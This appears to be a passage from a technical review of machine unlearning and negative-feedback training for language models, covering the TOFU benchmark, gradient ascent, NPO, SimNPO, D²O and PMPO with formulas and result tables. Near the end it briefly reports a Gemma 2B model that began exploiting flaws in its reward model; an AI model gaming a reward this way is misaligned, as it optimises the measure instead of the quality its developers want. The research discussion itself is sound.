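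Unlearning differs from training on user complaints in two ways. The disapproved outputs start out very likely, because the model has memorized them. Training also has a natural stopping point, when the outputs are as likely as they would be from a model retrained without them. Making them much less likely than that is also a mistake, because the model would again differ from the retrained one.

### The TOFU benchmark

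Most of the experiments below use a benchmark of invented people from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. GPT-4 made up 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, for a total of 4,000 pairs. No model knows these authors beforehand, so the experimenters control exactly where its knowledge of them comes from. They fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data. For comparison, they train another model, called the retrained model, on only the remaining authors.

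One question asks which genre the fictitious Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase of each right answer and five wrong answers in the same form, such as one naming romance. Maini and colleagues use these to calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of the five wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased right answer

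They adjust each probability for answer length by raising it to the power of one over the number of tokens. The ratio is low if the model has learned the answer and higher if it hasn't.

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detected difference between the models. Any higher value means only that no difference was detected, so a forget quality of 0.9 isn't clearly better than one of 0.6.

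Model utility measures how well the model still answers questions about three subjects: the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Each subject has three scores: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's wording and the right answer, and the truth ratio, rescaled so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores. A harmonic mean is close to zero whenever any one of its parts is, so a utility of zero shows that the model failed completely on at least one score, though not necessarily on all nine.

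### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent minimizes the average of log π(y|x) over the forget set. This is the original training loss with its sign reversed, and minimizing it is meant to undo the original training. But the loss has no lower bound, so training never reaches a minimum.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a linear classifier to show that the push doesn't fade either. The classifier has a vector θ_l for each class l, and the score of class l on an input x is θ_l · x. For a forget example with label l, the gradient of the gradient-ascent loss with respect to θ_l is

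(1 − p_l) x

Once the model has forgotten the example, p_l is close to zero and the gradient is close to x. Each further step of size η lowers the score by about η|x|², no matter how many steps came before.

The damage spreads to other inputs because the same vector scores them too. Each step changes the score of class l on another input x′ by about −η x·x′. Suppose that |x|² is 1, η is 0.1 and x·x′ is 0.2. A hundred steps after the model has forgotten the example, the score has dropped another 10 points on x and 2 points on x′. After a thousand steps, it has dropped 100 points on x and 20 on x′. If class l is the right answer for x′, the model now gets x′ wrong too, although none of those steps were needed to make it forget x. In a language model the classes are tokens, and a forgotten answer shares most of its tokens with everything else the model writes.

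Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 5 percent of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. They made ten passes through the forget set in batches of 32, or about 60 updates. Under gradient ascent, model utility quickly dropped to zero, the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply, and the answers turned into gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly to a peak below 0.05, then fell to almost nothing, because a model that writes gibberish is nothing like a model retrained without the forget set.

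Stopping early helps only if the trainer knows when to stop. On the 1 percent task, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then declined sharply. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping time across tasks.

Adding a retain loss makes gradient ascent safer, but the combined loss still has no lower bound. At the start, the model gives the tokens of both the answers to forget and the answers to retain a probability of about 0.99, so both terms push weakly. The gradient ascent term's push grows towards 1 as the answers to forget become less likely. The retain loss pushes back strongly only after some damage has made the answers to retain less likely too.

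The evidence on combining gradient ascent with a retain loss is mixed. Maini and colleagues found that retain data helped, but some of their models still wrote gibberish after two passes through the forget set. A model trained with a KL penalty on the retain set answered a question about an author's future with a sentence that ended in "running running running". They also saw utility fall sharply and then partly recover during training with a retain loss, so the result depends on when training stops. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also reports a significant drop in utility with gradient ascent and a retain loss. Replacing gradient ascent with a different penalty largely prevented the drop, which suggests that gradient ascent was the main cause.

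### NPO deletes the approved output from DPO

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-ratios of an approved and a disapproved output. A forget set has only disapproved outputs, so Zhang and colleagues delete the approved term and multiply the rest by 2/β:

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β r(x, y)) = (2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

Deleting the term is the same as assuming an approved output whose log-ratio stays at zero. The loss has a lower bound of zero, which it approaches as the disapproved output's probability approaches zero.

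The 1 inside the logarithm is what slows training down. Without it, the loss would be 2r, which is gradient ascent with steps twice as large. A very small β has a similar effect. In that case (π/π_ref)^β is approximately 1 + βr, and the loss becomes

(2/β) log 2 + r

The first term is constant, and r differs from log π only by the fixed log-probability under the reference model. In the limit β → 0, NPO's gradient therefore equals that of gradient ascent.

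For any other β, NPO multiplies each example's gradient-ascent gradient by the weight

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β) = 2σ(βr)

The table compares this weight with KTO's push on a disapproved output. It shows the push as a share of its starting size, with KTO's reference point at zero.

| Log-ratio of the disapproved output | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.01 | KTO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 1.76 | 1.10 | 0.42 |
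| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| −20 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| −50 | 0.013 | 0.76 | 0.027 |

The NPO and KTO penalties fade at the same exponential rate once a disapproved output has become very unlikely. They differ most when the output has become more likely during training, perhaps because its wording resembles something in the retain set. NPO's weight on such an output rises toward 2, whereas KTO's gradually falls toward zero. KTO is therefore safer when some labels are wrong. In unlearning, however, the trainer knows exactly which outputs should be removed, so there is little reason to weaken the penalty on the difficult ones.

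Apart from the constant factor 2/β, NPO's loss is also the term for disapproved outputs in BCO's loss before the reward shift is added. BCO treats the language model as a classifier of approved and disapproved outputs.

### How much NPO slows the collapse

Zhang and colleagues prove a result about speed for a logistic classifier with two classes. They assume that the forget examples number no more than the model's parameters, that their sizes stay within fixed limits and that they are nearly at right angles to one another, so that training on one hardly affects another. They also assume plain gradient descent, with a step size of at most 1 for NPO. They measure distance by how much the scores of the n forget examples have changed, taking the square root of the summed squares. After t steps of size η, the distance is

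for gradient ascent: between two constant multiples of ηt / √n

for NPO: between two values of the form C√n × log(C′ηt/n + 1)

The constants depend on the sizes of the examples and the starting parameters, and for NPO also on β. The distance from the starting model therefore grows at a steady rate under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO.

To see how large this difference is for a single output, suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the output's log-ratio by 1, and NPO with β = 0.1 multiplies each step by the output's NPO weight.

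| Steps | Log-ratio under gradient ascent | Log-ratio under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | about −8 |
| 100 | −100 | about −29 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | about −53 |
| 10,000 | −10,000 | about −76 |

NPO's log-ratio never stops falling, so under the theorem collapse is slower but still possible. The theorem also covers only the scores of the forget examples, not the knowledge the model should keep. Its assumption that examples barely affect one another is the hardest to accept for a language model, because penalties damage unrelated answers through interference between examples.

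The optimizer probably weakens the result further in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If all the penalties shrink together, AdamW partly restores the size of the updates. A retain loss changes this because its gradient doesn't shrink with the penalties, so it gains influence as they fade.

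A small experiment on artificial data comes closer to the theorem's setting. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 retain examples and 200 forget examples, then ran 2,000 steps of gradient descent with each unlearning method. They measured how far the predictions were from those of a retrained classifier. This distance kept growing on the retain examples under gradient ascent, even with a retain loss. It rose slowly and then levelled off under NPO with a retain loss, which gave the best trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

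### Results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO alone, with a retain loss, and with a KL penalty on the retain set. On the 5 percent task, these versions were the only methods they found to reach a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10 percent task, only NPO with a retain loss stayed above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 5 percent task with the same model and gave exact figures. The last three columns show how closely the model's wording matches the right answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

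| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

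With a retain loss, gradient ascent ends with nearly the same utility as negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO's clear advantages are a forget quality about 200 million times higher and much better answers about real authors.

After NPO, the model's wording overlap on the authors it was supposed to remember fell by about half, though its utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. Utility fell so little partly because some of the other scores rose. The probability of right answers about real authors, for example, went up from 0.44 to 0.50. Performance on facts far from the forget set barely changed. Maini and colleagues had seen the same order with gradient ascent and a retain loss, where performance fell most on the retained authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts.

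NPO also pushes the forgotten answers below the level of the retrained model. The length-adjusted probability of a forgotten answer is 0.99 before unlearning, 0.15 in the retrained model and 0.06 after NPO. (Fan and colleagues head this column as one minus the probability, but for the unlearned models that would mean that gradient ascent had left the memorized answers intact, so those rows must show the probability itself.)

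NPO's slower pace is a disadvantage if the trainer cares only about removing the targeted data. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares the effects of the two losses' gradients and finds that gradient ascent removes this data more strongly. This is consistent with the NPO weight, which falls below 1 as soon as an output becomes less likely.

### The retain loss and larger forget sets

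The retain loss mattered more as the forget set grew. When the model had to forget 20 or 30 percent of the authors, only NPO with a retain loss reached a forget quality above 0.05. At 50 percent, its forget quality was only about 0.001, still much better than that of the other methods.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the retain loss more weight. With a weight of 5 on the 50 percent task and 12 on a 90 percent task, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility exceeded 0.55. Both losses are averages, so the sizes of the two sets cancel out and the good text has 5 or 12 times the nominal weight of the penalties. These values are far above the 1 to 1.5 that KTO's rule recommends, but the comparison is loose because the model already knows the retained answers, and each contributes only a small gradient unless the penalties have damaged that knowledge.

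The results for large forget sets need some caution. For every task above 10 percent, Zhang and colleagues measured forget quality on the original 10 percent forget set, because only that set already had paraphrased and wrong answers. On the 90 percent task, the 400 remaining pairs are also the ones TOFU reserves for testing what the model has retained, so the retain loss must have trained on the same examples that later counted towards utility.

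Varying the weight of the retain loss on the 10 percent task gave a more surprising result. Utility rose steadily as the weight went from 0 to 5. Forget quality also rose until the weight reached 2, then started to fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent answer with the wrong details, as a retrained model would. If they are right, an anchor such as the retain loss also improves the forgetting itself, because it helps specify what the model should say instead, which a penalty can't do.

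Another way to specify what the model should write is to train it to say "I don't know." Models trained this way, or by DPO with "I don't know" as the approved output, tended to give that answer to common-sense questions too. On Fan and colleagues' 5 percent task, the "I don't know" method kept a utility of 0.57, but its forget quality was as low as that of gradient ascent alone, because a model retrained without the forgotten data would have guessed instead of saying "I don't know."

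Zhang and colleagues also compared NPO with a modified version of KTO on TOFU. Its loss was

−(2/β) log σ(z − βr)

where z is β times an estimate of the KL divergence, calculated from "I don't know" answers to the forget set's questions. This is NPO with a shifted reference point. Whenever z is positive, the shift makes the penalty weaker. If z is 2 and β is 0.1, for example, the weight at a log-ratio of −10 is 0.095, compared with 0.54 under NPO. The modified KTO didn't reach a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5 or 10 percent task, with or without a retain loss. Standard KTO's penalty has a different shape, so this comparison doesn't show how it would have done.

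### SimNPO removes the reference model

NPO's weight on an output depends on how far the output's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, regardless of how likely the output is now. Fan and colleagues call this problem reference model bias. Suppose a retrained model would give each of two 20-token answers a probability of about 0.15 per token, or a total log-probability of −38. The model being unlearned has memorized one of them and gives it 0.99 per token, so that answer's log-probability has to fall by about 38 nats. With β at 0.1, NPO's weight on the answer has dropped to 0.045 by the time it has fallen that far. The model never memorized the other answer, which is already at −38 and needs no penalty, but NPO starts with a weight of 1 on it.

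To test this, Fan and colleagues trained a model on the retained authors and half of the 5 percent forget set, then tried to unlearn both halves.

| Measure | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorized half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, other half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Fan and colleagues explain that NPO gives memorized answers a smaller weight because the reference model assigns them a higher probability. This isn't true at the first step, when the policy and the reference model are identical and every weight is 1. It becomes true later: if a memorized answer and another answer are now equally likely under the policy, the memorized one has fallen further from its reference probability and so has the smaller weight. They also point out that NPO behaves like gradient ascent early in training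 because every weight starts near 1, and they found that much of the loss of utility occurred then.

SimNPO, their alternative, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens. The margin γ makes the penalty stricter, and Fan and colleagues got the best balance with γ at zero. In that case, if p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, each example's weight is

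(1/|y|) × 2p^β / (1 + p^β)

For the two answers above and a β of 2.5, which is within the range that Fan and colleagues searched, the second factor is 0.99 for the memorized answer and 0.017 for the other. SimNPO therefore mainly changes the memorized answer, which is the one that needs to change. Dividing by the length also keeps long answers from dominating the update. NPO, which does not divide by length, had a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the 5 percent forget set but only 0.58 on the shorter half.

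On the full 5 percent task, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.58, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. These differences are too small to prove much, especially since both forget qualities are far above 0.05. The split test in the table is better evidence, and so is the Harry Potter task in MUSE, a benchmark for removing books and news articles. On the Harry Potter task, the score for knowledge the model should retain fell from 67.0 to 23.7 with NPO and to 48.3 with SimNPO. The gap was much smaller on MUSE's news task, where SimNPO scored 39.7 and NPO scored 37.6.

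*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports a much less favourable result. Models trained with SimNPO often moved far from the reference model and lost much of their utility, even with a retain loss. The paper attributes this to SimNPO having no term to control how far the model moves. NPO doesn't really have such a term either, because its loss keeps falling as the forgotten outputs become less probable relative to the reference model. The reference model only determines how quickly the penalty fades.

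Comparisons of SimNPO can also differ in whether they include good text. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without an explicit retain objective. The formula above has none, but Fan and colleagues combined that formula with a retain loss, so their results don't show that SimNPO is safe without one.

### Penalizing only some of the tokens

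NPO penalizes every word in an unwanted answer. In an answer about where someone was born, only the city is private, and the other words are ordinary. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why NPO loses so much utility. In its run on the 5 percent task, NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Fan and colleagues reported a much smaller drop, from 0.62 to 0.57, perhaps because their version of NPO included a retain loss.

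Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of finding the private words. In the first, they asked ChatGPT to pick them out. In the second, they hid each word in turn and had DistilBERT, a small language model, predict it from the rest of the sentence. They treated the words it predicted correctly as general and the others as unwanted.

Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74 percent. The general words became less likely even though they weren't penalized directly, as one would expect when all the words share the same parameters. Adding the ordinary prediction loss on the general words slowed the decline considerably. The trainer can therefore get some good text from each disapproved output instead of collecting it separately.

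Their final method also changes the penalty on the unwanted words. It lowers each unwanted token's score relative to its score in the reference model, instead of lowering its probability. In the earlier three-output example, an ordinary penalty on A left B at 0.44 and C at 0.12. Lowering only A's score until A had the same probability as before would leave B at 0.42 and C at 0.14, which keeps their original ratio of three to one.

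In theory, a model could satisfy this penalty by lowering the scores of all tokens equally, which would leave every probability unchanged. That doesn't seem to have happened, since Zhou and colleagues report that the model achieved a forget quality comparable to NPO's and kept most of its utility.

### Rankings and what they measure

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on ten measures and ranked SimNPO first, though they warn that the ranking procedure has limitations. Their software library includes NPO, gradient ascent, and gradient ascent with a retain loss. They note that earlier researchers had implemented NPO differently for TOFU and for MUSE, so NPO's results on the two benchmarks may not be for the same method.

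The measures are another source of doubt. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models that knew the forget set and 30 that didn't, then tested how well each measure separated the two groups. On wording overlap, a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scored higher than one without it 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An unlearned model can also keep information that it no longer produces. When Dorna and colleagues trained unlearned models on the forget set again, many recovered the answers faster than a model that had never seen them could learn them. Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO resisted this kind of retraining better than NPO, but its forget quality still declined as retraining continued.

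## Alignment training without approved answers

The unlearning experiments removed particular facts from a model. Other researchers have used disapproved outputs more broadly, to make a model harmless or helpful without asking people for approved answers. Three such methods work to some extent, but each depends on an anchor that carries information about good outputs, so the model learns from more than its negative labels.

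### The argument that bad examples are cheaper

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) argue in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that bad examples cost much less to collect than good ones. Users report harmful answers for free, and red teams, who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, can automate much of the search for more. Good answers often have to come from paid writers. Yao and colleagues add that a single harmful answer can destroy the trust built by hundreds of good ones. A developer with little money should therefore stop the harmful answers first, even if the model produces nonsense in their place.

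Binary feedback weakens the argument that approved answers are harder to collect than disapproved ones. A thumbs-up takes a user no more work than a thumbs-down, so approvals take more work only when a developer wants people to write good answers from scratch. The argument holds better for prompts on which the model almost never gives an acceptable answer, because users have little to approve.

Complaints also continue after the first round of training. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about cost but warns that repeated rounds can reduce a model's general abilities and undo earlier removals.

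### Gradient ascent with two anchors

Yao and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

ε₁ L_forget + ε₂ L_mismatch + ε₃ L_normal

L_forget is gradient ascent on harmful answers to harmful prompts. L_mismatch is the ordinary prediction loss on the same prompts, each paired with unrelated answers from normal text. L_normal is a KL divergence between the original model and the new one on normal prompts.

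This KL divergence averages over the original model's predictions, whereas the one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) averages over the new model's. It becomes large when the new model stops producing outputs that the original would have produced, which is the kind of damage penalties tend to cause.

Before adding the anchors, Yao and colleagues tried gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, yet the model still answered harmful prompts with insults and bad advice. Training had made the penalized answers very unlikely, but a harmful question has many others. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered harmful prompts with blank space or gibberish, but by then it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

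An ordinary prediction loss on normal text didn't preserve the model's answers well, and the KL divergence worked better. The normal text also had to match the format of the harmful examples. If the harmful examples are questions and the normal text comes from books, a model can satisfy both losses by writing nonsense after every question. Yao and colleagues therefore paired harmful questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with ordinary questions from TruthfulQA.

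The table gives their results for OPT-1.3B. A moderation model measured the harmfulness of replies to 200 prompts of each kind. "Distinct tokens" is the share of different tokens in the replies to new harmful prompts. The last column is a reward model's score for answers to ordinary questions, where higher is better.

| Training | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Distinct tokens | Ordinary questions |
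|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent, KL anchor | 1% | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent, KL anchor, mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |

The row without the mismatch loss still includes the KL anchor, at twice the penalty's nominal weight. In the corresponding runs on larger models, the anchor had 10 and 20 times the penalty's weight.

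Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can align a model better than RLHF in about 2 percent of the computing time. They timed both methods on the same type of chip, so the time saving is real, but the claim about alignment is much narrower than it sounds. On new prompts, gradient ascent gave 6 harmful answers and RLHF gave 15, but the moderation model counts a blank reply as harmless. With the mismatch loss, which produced more varied text, the count was 14, almost the same as for RLHF. They also left most RLHF settings at their defaults, so RLHF might have done better with more tuning.

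### What replaces the harmful answers

After gradient ascent with the KL anchor, OPT-1.3B replied to harmful prompts mostly with blank space or meaningless strings. Yao and colleagues accept this as the best outcome available, because the data has no examples of helpful replies to those prompts.

They say the mismatch loss keeps the model's language intact because the unrelated answers are grammatical. The evidence for this is weak. On OPT-1.3B, the run with the mismatch loss produced more varied replies, but it used a tenth of the learning rate of the run without it, which may explain the difference. On OPT-2.7B, where both runs had the same learning rate, replies were less varied with the mismatch loss, with a distinct-token share of 0.22 compared with 0.27 without it.

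The same method reduced false answers without teaching the model any true ones. Yao and colleagues penalized wrong answers to misleading questions, and OPT-1.3B's rate of false answers to new misleading questions fell from 60 to 9 percent. The share of distinct tokens fell to 0.01, so the model was mostly repeating a character or two. Yao and colleagues explain that the model only has to recognise the misleading questions and avoid answering them. It still answered the ordinary questions that the KL term covered.

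Replacing the unrelated answers with one fixed sentence, "I can't assist it.", solved most of the problem. The harmful rate on new prompts was again 3 percent, and the share of distinct tokens was 0.82. But this sentence is an approved answer and takes almost no effort to write, so developers have little reason to train without approved answers for requests that a model should simply refuse.

Even without the fixed sentence, the training isn't strictly negative-only, because the KL term uses the original model's behaviour on ordinary prompts as its standard and the mismatch loss supplies well-formed sentences. Neither includes a good answer to a harmful prompt, and the trained models write nonsense in response to such prompts.

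### The model's own answers in place of approved ones

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) are concerned with the quality of approved answers rather than their cost. Both answers are unsafe in 47 percent of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, so raising the probability of the preferred answer often reinforces a harmful one. This problem comes more from relative labels than from approvals in general, because a rater who judged each answer separately could disapprove of both.

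Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), keeps only the disapproved answer y_l and has the model write K other answers, y_1 to y_K, to the same prompt. The loss is

L = −log σ( β × average of r(x, y_i) − α r(x, y_l) )

This is the DPO loss with the average log-ratio of the model's own answers in place of the approved answer's log-ratio. Without that average, it would be the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor. Duan and colleagues set α and β to 0.1 and K to 11, giving 154,176 self-generated answers for 14,016 disapproved ones. Since the loss averages the eleven answers, each has one eleventh of the disapproved answer's weight, and the two sides have equal total weight.

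A simpler approach would be to pair each of the eleven self-generated answers with the disapproved answer and train on the pairs with ordinary DPO. The two methods differ in how they treat a self-generated answer that is harmful. Suppose training has lowered that answer's log-ratio to −20, while the other ten are at 2 and the disapproved answer is at −10. DPO would give the harmful answer's pair a coefficient of 0.73 and each of the other pairs 0.23, so it would push hardest to raise the harmful answer's probability again. D²O uses the average log-ratio of the eleven answers, which is zero, so every answer has the same coefficient of 0.27.

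Because D²O averages inside the logistic function and −log σ is convex, its loss can never exceed the average DPO loss over the same eleven pairs. This makes it a lower bound on the DPO loss, whereas BCO's loss is an upper bound. A low D²O loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low DPO loss, so the case for averaging this way has to rest on experiments.

Duan and colleagues trained another group's reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early model that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions. Separate reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). They also used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the original Alpaca's.

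| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent with an anchor | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuning on self-generated answers only | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
| DPO, 14,016 human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, 297,394 human-labelled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO, same data as D²O | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
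| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

D²O was the least harmful, even compared with DPO on the full dataset. Its MMLU score was 38.7, nearly the same as Alpaca's 38.6, so it shows no sign of collapse. However, it was less helpful than the original model, while DPO on the same data was not. Duan and colleagues told GPT-4 to put harmlessness first, so the win rates mostly reflect safety. Two human raters compared answers to 200 prompts and found D²O more harmless than DPO on the full dataset and about as helpful.

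The gradient ascent result conflicts with that of Yao and colleagues, even though the run followed their method. Duan and colleagues describe the outcome as catastrophic unlearning, but harmfulness barely changed and MMLU stayed at 38.6. A model that training had hardly altered would get the same scores. Yao and colleagues found that harmful answers persisted long after the loss had risen, so this run may have been too short or too gentle.

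### The instructions behind the self-generated answers

D²O's success depends on how Alpaca wrote its answers. Duan and colleagues placed one of eleven moral instructions before each prompt. Most were instructions to avoid harmful, illegal or prejudiced content, and one was to use the tone of a caring friend or therapist. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to answer each prompt as if the instruction were still there.

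They also trained versions of D²O with one part missing:

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| No new samples during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8% |
| No self-generated answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Self-generated answers without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

Without the instructions, nearly all of the improvement disappears. GPT-4 rated 80 percent of this version's answers at least as good as Alpaca's but only 22 percent better, so most were ties. This version is also less safe than one trained without self-generated answers. Alpaca's ordinary answers to these prompts are often harmful, so raising their probability to preserve the model's abilities also preserves its faults and works against the penalties.

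The human labels in D²O are thus all disapprovals, but the instructions describe the desired behaviour in words. Fine-tuning on the instructed answers alone, with no penalties, reduced harmfulness to −1.44, and penalties alone reduced it to −0.91. Using both reduced it much further. The MMLU score of the model fine-tuned without penalties fell to 27.0, but Duan and colleagues trained it with 100 times D²O's learning rate and for three passes instead of one, so the missing penalties may not have caused the drop.

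Duan and colleagues go further and conclude that human disapprovals matter more than human approvals. They base this on DPO's harmfulness scores, which were better with human disapprovals and instructed answers (−2.97) than with pairs that GPT-3.5 had labelled (−0.73). This comparison changes the approved answers as well as the disapproved ones, so it can't separate their effects. The disapproval labels may also be noisy, since an automatic classifier flagged only 47 percent of the disapproved answers as harmful, compared with 41 percent of the whole dataset.

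A test on Phi-3-mini, a newer and smaller model from Microsoft, shows more clearly what good approved answers add. Duan and colleagues had the model correct its own answers and used GPT-4o to select the best. Harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Better approved answers mostly improved helpfulness, which penalties on unsafe text do little to define.

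### Deriving the KL term

Yao and colleagues added a KL term because their models broke without one. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) show that such a term follows from the goal of producing approved outputs. They call the resulting method PMPO. Their paper, *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, also appeared as *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*.

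The goal is to maximize the probability that an output of the policy is approved:

log Σ_y π(y|x) p(approved | x, y)

Expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method, does this by alternating between two steps. One step builds a better target distribution from the current reference model, and the other fits the policy to it. The target keeps the reference model's approved outputs and rescales them to sum to one:

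q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) p(approved | x, y) / (1 − d)

Here d is the share of the reference model's outputs that are disapproved. Fitting the policy means maximizing the average of log π(y|x) over this target, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the approved outputs.

To use disapproved outputs instead, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace p(approved) with 1 − p(disapproved). The quantity to maximize becomes

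[ average of log π over all reference outputs − d × average of log π over disapproved outputs ] / (1 − d)

The average over all reference outputs equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. Multiplying everything by (1 − d)/d then gives

−(average of log π over disapproved outputs) − (1/d) KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The left term is gradient ascent, and the right term is the anchor. The KL divergence averages over the reference model's outputs, as in Yao and colleagues' method.

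In the earlier three-output model, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If only A is disapproved, d is 0.60 and the KL weight is 1.67. The best policy then has probabilities of 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. B is still three times as likely as C, whereas plain penalties on A increased that ratio.

For a single prompt, the result is algebraically identical to fine-tuning on approved outputs, which the trainer obtains by removing the disapproved outputs from everything the reference model produces. The method therefore assumes that every output without a disapproval is good. This is reasonable when a program or a reward model has judged every sample, but not when the feedback comes from users, who rate few answers, because the anchor would then preserve every bad answer that nobody reported.

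### How strong the KL term has to be

In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/d with one constant, β, for all prompts. They also add the approved outputs back with a weight α:

α × (average of log π over approved outputs) − (1 − α) × (average of log π over disapproved outputs) − β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

When training uses only disapproved outputs, α is zero and β must be at least 1/d. If β is smaller, the penalty on each disapproved output outweighs the anchor's pull on it, and the objective has no maximum. If β is larger than 1/d, the disapproved outputs keep some of their probability. In the example above, a β of 2 leaves A with a probability of 0.20.

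The required β is higher when disapprovals are rare. It is 1.1 for a prompt with 90 percent bad outputs and 10 for a prompt with 10 percent. This is because the penalty term is an average over disapproved outputs, so it doesn't shrink when there are fewer of them. A single β can't suit both prompts, much as a single class weight can't balance two topics with opposite approval rates.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated robots. For each situation, the current policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function marked the best two as approved and the worst two as disapproved. Because half the samples were disapproved, the derivation requires a β of 2, which they used by default for disapproved-only runs. They also tried β values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

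- With approved actions only, performance hardly depended on β, and training worked without a KL term.
- With disapproved actions only, β had to be above 1, and removing the KL term could quickly cause collapse.
- With both, a wider range of β allowed some learning, but the best results needed a value above 0.5.

Values between 1 and 2 worked better than expected from the derivation. One likely reason is that training stopped before the lack of a maximum mattered. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also replaced the reference model regularly with a newer copy of the policy and labelled fresh samples from it, so errors had less time to build up.

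The language experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and about 500,000 prompts from real conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model labelled two as approved and two as disapproved. The reward rose whether training used approved answers, disapproved answers or both, and it rose fastest with both. Training on disapproved answers alone was stable only when β was high enough. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the condition as β > 1 − α, which here means β > 1. The model trained on both kinds of answer later began to exploit flaws in the reward model, and GPT-4 rated its answers as getting worse.

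This is good evidence that the loss can work without its term for approved outputs, but much weaker evidence that a developer can do without approvals. The reward model had learned from human preference pairs, and each label depended on a comparison with three other answers to the same prompt. The model being trained also received new labels throughout training, which a fixed set of complaints can't provide.

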